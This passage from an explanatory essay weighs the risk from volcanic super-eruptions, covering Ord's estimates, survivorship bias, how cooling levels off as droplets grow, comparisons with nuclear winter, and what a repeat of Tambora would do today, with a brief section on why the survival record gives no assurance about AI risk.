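Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk per century implies that, if a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years, about one in 60 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nobody can measure that fraction, and we can't test it against humanity's survival so far. At that risk, humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so we should expect to have survived whether Ord is right or the risk is zero.

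Ord writes that his figures are meant only to be the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone can know such risks even that well. Ord has also used his book's errata page to correct a numerical mistake in the section on super-eruptions. According to the forum's topic page *Supervolcano*, he calls in the book for better research on the "very rough estimates" of how often super-eruptions happen.

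Estimates of the risk of extinction alone can be far lower. Another forum post, *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, puts the risk from super-eruptions at about 3 in 100 trillion a year. A number that small is hard to justify, given how little is known about the largest eruptions. The claim that the risk of extinction is low is less controversial. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

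### Survivorship bias

One objection to the survival argument is that only survivors can make it. Suppose intelligent life could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact. Every astronomer would then find no impacts in the previous 10 million years, however common impacts were in general. Perhaps humanity's long survival is likewise necessary for anyone to be here to study it, and is therefore weak evidence about the danger from volcanoes.

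Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second waiting time to their model, the time until humans can study their own past, and counting only the cases in which people reach that stage before going extinct. In the simplest version, the ability arrives by chance at a constant rate. A slower rate increases the bias, but only up to a limit, at which the chance of a record as long as ours rises from e^(−μT) to (1 + μT)e^(−μT). This raises the looser ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 a year, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

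The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, the populations that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early. If humans typically died out after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, a few lucky populations would still develop it, but nearly all of them would do so within the first few thousand years, because so few would last longer. Their history would be much shorter than ours.

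This reply fails if science can't develop early. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, anyone able to ask the question would belong to a species that had already survived at least that long. Only the last 5,000 years would then count as evidence, and the looser upper limit on the risk would be 1 in 2,200 a year, which is too high to be useful.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible because cultural change always involves some chance. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be 100,000 years ahead of others, science could conceivably have developed much earlier than it did.

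Dating fossils takes far more knowledge than making art, however, and science may have had to come late. Farming and writing arose in the warm period that began about 10,000 years ago, and Baum notes that its favourable climate may have been crucial for civilisation. Our species has seen only one other such period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science needs a warm period, it could have arisen at fewer times than the simplest model assumes. But in a very dangerous world, survivors would still be much more likely to find themselves in the first warm period than in the second.

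Survivorship bias affects evidence from other species less, since their extinctions have little to do with whether humans are here to count them. Even a high estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, equals a risk of only 1 in 5,600 per century. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. Several coincided with flood basalts, which are lava eruptions like Laki's but vastly larger and lasting hundreds of thousands of years. Flood basalts occur about once every 20 to 30 million years. These figures fit a low natural extinction rate, so survivorship bias probably doesn't overturn the argument from humanity's survival.

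### Foragers and modern civilisation

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, raises a more serious problem. People foraged in small groups for almost all of the 200,000 years. Their survival shows that some humans can live through a super-eruption, but it is very weak evidence about whether a global economy could.

Baum's preferred kind of counterexample is a hazard that has become much more dangerous as society has changed. For most of human history, solar storms did practically no harm. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and a similar one today could damage power grids and satellites. Even if foragers lived through thousands of such storms, we could learn nothing about our own risk from their survival.

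Volcanoes are a less extreme case, because cold and darkness threaten anyone who needs plants or animals for food. Even so, the relevant record is much shorter than 200,000 years, because civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old. If T is 10,000 years and μ is the rate of global collapse, the looser ceiling is 1 in 43 per century, which rules out very little.

Civilisation has also never faced a super-eruption. The last one happened in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, as the volcanologist Mike Cassidy pointed out in reply to the forum post on tail risk. There have probably been 8 to 16 magnitude 7 eruptions in the past 10,000 years, but only Tambora erupted at that scale after industrialisation began. Tambora is therefore much more important to the question of collapse than to that of extinction.

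Cassidy also considers Ord's approach "too reductionist". Societies rarely collapse for one reason, and the largest eruptions don't always coincide with the worst collapses. An eruption's location can matter as much as its size, for example if the eruption blocks a trade route or damages harvests in a major grain region. Cassidy still accepts that an eruption is unlikely to cause extinction on its own.

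Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They limit their ceiling to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and note that people now live in more places, in greater numbers and with better technology than their ancestors. They also show how much modern conditions would have to worsen a natural risk for it to exceed the ceiling. For instance, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease would be at least 14 times the old natural rate, so most of the danger would come from the way people live now. This is a good defence of the claim about extinction, but it doesn't cover collapse, and Ord himself notes that the survival argument applies most neatly to extinction.

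How much this matters depends on what happens after a collapse. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think that survivors would very probably recover, so a collapse would be terrible but would rarely destroy humanity's long-term future. Baum is less confident and gives collapse a moral weight, w, between 0 (no lasting loss) and 1 (as bad as extinction). For people who care chiefly about the distant future, the survival argument covers most of the risk if w is close to 0 but leaves out much of it if w is large. For anyone concerned with the people alive today, a disaster that killed half of them would be about half as bad as extinction, whatever happened in later centuries.

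Baum does not show that the volcanic risk is high. He gives no probability that an eruption would cause collapse and notes that nobody has studied how large one would have to be. He leaves volcanoes out of his list of the natural hazards with the most potential for high risk, which consists of pandemics, solar storms, and asteroid strikes that a government might mistake for a nuclear attack. His argument makes the risk of collapse more uncertain, but the case for a low risk of extinction remains strong.

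### Why the record offers no such assurance about AI

The survival argument applies only to dangers that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are too new for humanity's 200,000-year survival to show that the risk from either is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this conclusion is far more speculative than their upper bound on natural risk. They consider it unwise to dismiss dangers such as artificial general intelligence.

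A short record cannot rule out a high risk, but it is not evidence of one. Baum gives a standard formula, 1/(3n), for the yearly chance of something that has never happened in n years. It gives 1 in 600,000 for human extinction over 200,000 years, and about 1 in 230 for the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and Baum's paper. Almost all of the difference comes from the length of the two records. The formula would give a still higher number for any technology invented last year, including a harmless one.

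Estimates of AI risk therefore have to come from arguments about the technology itself. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, a thousand times his figure for super-eruptions. He explained it to Wiblin and colleagues as a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Both probabilities were judgements, whereas geological evidence can at least be used to estimate how likely a super-eruption is.

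In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his estimate of 1 in 10 and said that none of his main estimates had changed much. He thought that competition between large companies had made AI more dangerous, that government interest had helped, and that the shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. Other people's estimates vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. They add that many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

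## What can the two eruptions tell us about a super-eruption, a nuclear winter or a repeat today?

Nobody has measured a super-eruption or watched hundreds of cities burn at once, so estimates of their effects have to start from smaller events. Tambora is a better starting point than Laki because it sent its sulphur high into the tropical stratosphere, and there is little doubt that it caused most of the cold of 1816.

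### Scaling Tambora up to Toba

The largest explosive eruption of the past few hundred thousand years was that of Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. It produced at least 2,800 cubic kilometres of magma, according to *Supereruptions as a Threat to Civilizations on Earth-like Planets* (Rampino, 2002). That is 56 to 93 times as much as Tambora produced.

Rampino lists 200 million tonnes of stratospheric aerosol and 0.8 °C of northern cooling for Tambora, and 2,200–4,400 million tonnes of aerosol for Toba. If cooling rose in step with aerosol, Toba would have cooled the hemisphere by 9–18 °C. Rampino's own estimate is 3–5 °C. (The simple multiplication gets worse with newer figures. Tambora's 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide would make only about 100 million tonnes of aerosol, and the answer for Toba doubles to 18–35 °C.)

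The same list shows that cooling does not rise in proportion to the amount of aerosol. Tambora produced nearly seven times as much aerosol as Pinatubo but only twice the cooling. Extending a curve through those two eruptions to Toba gives a cooling of about 2–2.5 °C, although two points are too few to fix the curve's shape with confidence.

The main reason is droplet size. Droplets in a dense cloud grow as they collide and merge, and as fresh acid condenses on them. A droplet with twice the radius holds eight times as much acid but blocks only four times as much sunlight, so each tonne of acid blocks half as much. Larger droplets also fall sooner. The haze also traps some of the heat leaving the ground, and this effect depends much less on droplet size. At an average radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the trapped heat cancels out the lost sunlight. A haze of larger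 droplets would warm the planet.

*Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions* (McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues, 2024) examines how droplet size changes the effect on climate. The researchers assume that droplet radius grows as the mass of sulphur dioxide to the power k. If all the extra sulphur forms new droplets, k is 0 and the droplets stay as small as Pinatubo's, about 0.55 micrometres. If it all goes into the same number of droplets, k is 1/3, because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. For Toba they assume 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, 111 times Pinatubo's amount, though published estimates run from 70 to 6,600 million. The droplets' peak radius would then have been between 0.55 and 2.6 micrometres. Over roughly that range, their climate model gives results from 11 °C of cooling to 2 °C of warming.

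The 1257 eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, helps narrow this down. It released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, twice as much as Tambora, and tree rings suggest that summers on northern land then cooled by about 1 °C. Simulations with Pinatubo-sized droplets came out much too cold, and only those with droplet radii of about 0.86–1.22 micrometres matched the tree rings. On the best-estimate curve through Pinatubo and Samalas, cooling peaks below 1 °C, at around 200 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and larger releases produce less cooling.

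| Basis of the estimate | Peak cooling from an eruption like Toba |
|---|---|
| Tambora's cooling multiplied by the aerosol | 9–18 °C |
| Rampino | 3–5 °C |
| Other climate models | 2–4 °C in some, over 8 °C in others |
| McGraw and colleagues, best estimate | none, possibly a slight warming |
| McGraw and colleagues, most pessimistic curve | about 5 °C |

The abstract's main claim is that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C, however large the eruption. That limit relies heavily on tree rings from one eruption, and tree rings may understate the coldest years, because growth can slow only so much and each ring also reflects the weather of earlier years. Cassidy objects that such records show more than 1.5 °C of cooling after an eruption around 540, which was smaller than a super-eruption. But those records mostly cover northern summers, and the limit is for the whole planet. In most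 of the simulations that *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes* (McGraw and Polvani, 2025) examines, land farther south cooled only half as much.

Cassidy's point about timing is harder to answer. A super-eruption may last for years, with pauses, and several smaller pulses of sulphur would make smaller droplets, which cool more per tonne. Dutta, Hopcroft and colleagues (2024), in *Surface air temperature response to strong volcanic clusters*, simulated a series of eruptions during the last ice age. Each cooled the planet by about 0.5–1.5 °C, and the cooling seemed to grow with successive eruptions.

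The warming is doubtful too. McGraw and colleagues fixed the droplet sizes in their main simulations and did not account for large droplets falling faster. When they used a model that simulates droplet growth, k was about 1/4 and the droplets never became large enough to warm the planet. Luis Millán, a NASA scientist who was not involved, wants a systematic comparison of models and more laboratory work on droplet size, according to a NASA article by Sally Younger.

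The limit of 1.5 °C is plausible but far from certain. The broader finding, that cooling levels off as eruptions get larger, has much more support. Even a climate scientist whom Cassidy consulted about the paper's weaknesses accepts it. If the best-estimate curve is right, Tambora cooled the globe by nearly as much as volcanic sulphur can.

Cooling of 5 °C would harm food production far more than cooling of 1.5 °C. Rampino cites estimates that a growing season 2–3 °C colder than normal would destroy Canada's wheat, and that one 3–4 °C colder would end all grain production there. A single freezing night at the wrong time could ruin Asia's rice. These are local temperatures, which can fall much further than the global average.

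Ash doesn't level off in the same way. Past super-eruptions at Yellowstone, in the western United States, left compacted ash 20 centimetres thick as far as 1,500 kilometres away. A repeat could stop farming for years in one of the world's main grain regions, even if the planet barely cooled. Tambora is a poor guide to this because so much of its debris ended up in the sea.

### Did Toba nearly wipe out humanity?

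Some geneticists have inferred that the human population fell to a few thousand sometime before about 60,000 years ago. Rampino and others linked this to Toba, but archaeology gives that link little support. People kept living at sites in northern India and South Africa through the eruption, and sediments in Lake Malawi, in East Africa, show little change in the life there. McGraw and colleagues' simulation of Toba with the strongest cooling had the area around the lake cool by more than 4 °C, enough to kill off species that in fact survived.

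This is good evidence against the most extreme versions of the story, but it comes from only a few places and doesn't show how many people died. An archaeologist with only tools as evidence could easily miss a loss of life on the scale of Iceland's after Laki.

Vasco Grilo calculated the 3-in-100-trillion yearly risk of extinction from super-eruptions using the most pessimistic curve from McGraw and colleagues. He put the yearly chance of at least 5 °C of cooling at about 3 in 100 million, then multiplied it by a one-in-a-million chance that such cooling would cause extinction. He based the second number on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. It is a rough background rate and very weak evidence of what people would do after several failed harvests. Cassidy considers it unscientific to put a number on something so uncertain.

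### Soot compared with sulphate

A nuclear weapon releases about a third of its energy as a pulse of heat, which can start fires far beyond the area the blast destroys, according to Scientific Frontline's *What Is* (2026). Soot from those fires would cause a nuclear winter. Sulphate mostly scatters sunlight, but soot absorbs it, heating the upper atmosphere and leaving the ground below dark and cold.

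Tambora blasted most of its gas to 20–25 kilometres. Smoke first rises only as far as the fire's heat can carry it, but sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift it further. Like sulphate, soot stays up for long only if it reaches the stratosphere, where it can remain for years. Tambora's aerosol lasted about three years. The climate could take more than a decade to respond fully to the soot, and the oceans could stay colder for decades after it had gone, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

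Soot is also far more potent. In modelling by Toon and colleagues (2014), about 60 million tonnes of it cool the surface by 5 °C. On the most pessimistic volcanic curve, the same cooling takes 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The growth of acid droplets that may limit volcanic cooling has no direct equivalent for soot, so a low ceiling for super-eruptions would not imply a low one for nuclear war. (The effect of smoke may also level off once the cloud is thick enough, but by then very little sunlight would be getting through.)

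Researchers can use eruptions to test how well climate models handle a sudden loss of sunlight, and the results so far are not very encouraging. McGraw and Polvani compared models with tree rings for the three most sulphur-rich eruptions of the past thousand years: Samalas, an unidentified tropical volcano in 1458, and Tambora. The models generally simulated more cooling than the tree rings indicate, and one simulated a drop of over 5 °C in northern summer temperatures after Samalas. Three of the models used identical aerosol inputs but still gave different results for the aerosol's effect on the balance of sunlight and heat.

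If climate models exaggerate the response to any dimming of sunlight, they probably exaggerate nuclear winter too. But some of the error may come from how they treat sulphate droplets, and that part wouldn't apply to soot. The tree-ring estimates could also be wrong. Comparing the models with tree rings therefore gives us a reason to distrust precise forecasts of nuclear winter, but only a weak reason to expect a mild one.

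### How much soot would burning cities produce?

Estimates of nuclear winter depend most on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which we can't learn from eruptions. Researchers who expect a severe winter point out that cities hold a lot of fuel. Many fires could merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air might carry soot to the stratosphere, and there is evidence that intense fires can lift material to about that height.

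Sceptics question how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere. Many early studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's arsenals could supply, and some assumed that countries would use every weapon they had. The National Academies consider it more likely that they would use about half. Past city fires are a doubtful guide to how cities would burn today, because building materials and fire standards have changed. A blast can also put out flames and bury fuel under rubble, though the rubble may smoulder and start larger fires later. Rain may wash out much of the soot before it rises high enough to affect the climate, and many studies simply assumed how high the smoke would rise.

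The US Congress ordered the National Academies' study, which came out in June 2025. Its committee set out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear detonations, but did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any of them would cool the planet. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond. The study therefore supports neither the sceptics' belief that the soot would stay low nor the more confident forecasts of global famine. It mainly recommends that many teams run the same scenarios through different models. At the launch, speakers called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

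Forecasts of famine start from an assumed amount of soot or cooling. Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) modelled a limited war between India and Pakistan that cools the world by 1.8 °C for five years and cuts rain and snow by 8%. Crop production falls by 11% worldwide, and by 20–50% north of 30° N. Xia and colleagues (2022) considered larger wars, which would leave about 2,380 kilocalories of food per person per day with 47 million tonnes of soot, and only 1,080 with 150 million tonnes. Even those amounts assume that the world shares food equally, eats the crops now fed to animals and wastes nothing at home. According to Jehn's 2026 opinion piece, *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, calorie production falls by about 90% in the most extreme scenario.

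### If Tambora erupted today

Grilo expects a repeat of Tambora to kill a smaller share of humanity than the 1815 eruption did. He estimates that the 1815 eruption killed about 0.02% of the people then alive, based on a figure of 71,000 deaths that he tripled as a guess to include deaths elsewhere. The world has since become much richer, and farming is a much smaller part of the economy. The death rate from one severe form of malnutrition fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019. Grilo takes this as a sign that people now cope better with small food shocks, and he expects the same for large ones.

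Cassidy and Lara Mani, a volcanologist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accept that the world has become more resilient in some ways but think it also has new weaknesses. Much of the world's food comes from a few regions and passes through a few narrow straits. Mani and colleagues (2021) identified seven places where shipping lanes, cables or other vital links run close to active volcanoes, including the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean. An eruption in one of these places could cause worldwide shortages even if it were far smaller than Tambora's.

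Governments could make the shortages worse, as they did in 1816–17, when German rulers stopped grain from reaching Switzerland. Jehn warns that export bans after a global catastrophe could leave people starving even if there was still enough food.

Cassidy says an eruption in 1982 led to drought in Ethiopia and a famine that killed half a million people. Grilo replies that civil war and the government's military policies also caused that famine, so the eruption can't account for all the deaths. He adds that the more things have to go wrong together, the less likely the disaster is. Cassidy answers that they often have gone wrong together. The famines of 1784 and 1817 are good examples, but they don't show how often an eruption will coincide with a war or a bad government.

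Cassidy and Mani also cite research suggesting that global warming could make volcanic cooling up to 60% stronger, partly because air in the stratosphere now spreads aerosol towards the poles faster. With that increase, they estimate that Samalas would cause about 4 °C of cooling instead of 2.5 °C. But the 2.5 °C comes from a climate model, and tree rings show only about 1 °C of summer cooling on northern land. Adding 60% to the tree-ring figure gives 1.6 °C.

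There is the same doubt about the crop losses. Cassidy and Mani treat the 1.8 °C cooling in the India–Pakistan study as typical of a magnitude 7 eruption, but estimates of the cooling after Tambora are only 0.4–0.8 °C for the tropics and northern latitudes. An 11% loss lasting five years is therefore probably too pessimistic for a simple repeat of 1815.

Smaller cooling can still do damage. Boyd and Cassidy (2026) report in *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger* that world maize production fell by 9% after Pinatubo, though an El Niño may have contributed. Haze can benefit other plants by scattering light onto more of their leaves, and one study found that Pinatubo's haze increased photosynthesis in a forest.

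Changes in rainfall may be less of a danger than many people expect. In a version of McGraw and Polvani's model that matched the modest cooling in tree rings after Samalas, up to about 30% of the world's land had temperatures outside the range of the previous century in some seasons. Exceptionally wet or dry conditions became about twice as common, but only for two seasons. The models agreed on drying over a large region only in parts of equatorial Africa and South America. McGraw and Polvani leave open whether 1 °C of sudden cooling could itself be a severe global threat.

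Grilo's case is strongest for a single bad year in which trade keeps working. Cassidy agrees that the world could absorb a short shock under those conditions, but worries more about several poor years in a row. Boyd and Cassidy expect one eruption to disrupt societies for two to four years, and a cluster of eruptions to cause a slump of 7 to 15 years. Neither has happened at Tambora's scale in the era of modern trade, so greater wealth is a good reason to expect a lower death rate than in 1815 but doesn't guarantee one.

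### Preparing for the next one

In June 2026, researchers and policymakers met at the University of St Andrews in Scotland to discuss what past eruptions did to climate and society. The organisers put the likely cost of a massive, climate-changing eruption in the trillions of dollars, according to About Manchester's *learning from history to prepare for the next massive volcanic eruption*. Participants worked through imagined repeats of two magnitude 7 eruptions, one at Kikai in Japan and one near Naples in Italy. They drew up a timeline of the likely effects and marked when a government could still limit the harm.

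Boyd and Cassidy want countries to add large, distant eruptions to their national risk assessments and to test whether food, fuel, medicine and shipping would hold up. The same food plans could cover volcanic and nuclear winter. Jehn points out that the UK's risk register includes volcanic eruptions but nothing on the scale of a global famine, which could kill tens of millions of people. Switzerland plans for a moderate eruption in Europe. Jehn also wants governments to agree on trade rules before an emergency, and to pay for pilot projects on foods that need little sunlight or no fertiliser.

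Stored food would give people only limited protection from a super-eruption. In 2002, Rampino estimated that the world's grain reserves would last about two months, whereas a super-eruption might ruin several harvests. Two months of grain would cover much more of the shortfall after an eruption like Tambora, provided that it reached the people who needed it.

We also need a better scale for deciding which volcanoes to worry about. At St Andrews, the volcanologist Anja Schmidt argued for ranking eruptions by their effect on climate. Laki scores only 4 on the usual explosivity index and Tambora scores 7, even though Laki released about twice as much sulphur dioxide. Schmidt estimated a 70% chance of an eruption before 2100 that cools the planet as much as Pinatubo did.

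Other proposals concern the people who live near volcanoes. The World Meteorological Organization's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* calls for more monitoring, a common alert format and money that is available before disaster strikes. Cassidy's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis* argues for concentrating on poorly monitored volcanoes in Latin America, Africa, the Pacific and south-east Asia. Warnings might have saved many of the roughly 11,000 people Tambora killed directly, but they would not have prevented the harvest failures.

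Mani and Cassidy have called governments' lack of investment "reckless", according to CSER, Mani's research centre. They have also founded a charity to reduce volcanic risk. Grilo agrees the world should take the risk seriously, but thinks donors who want to do the most good should support this work only if it compares well with the best health charities, which can save a life for about $5,000.
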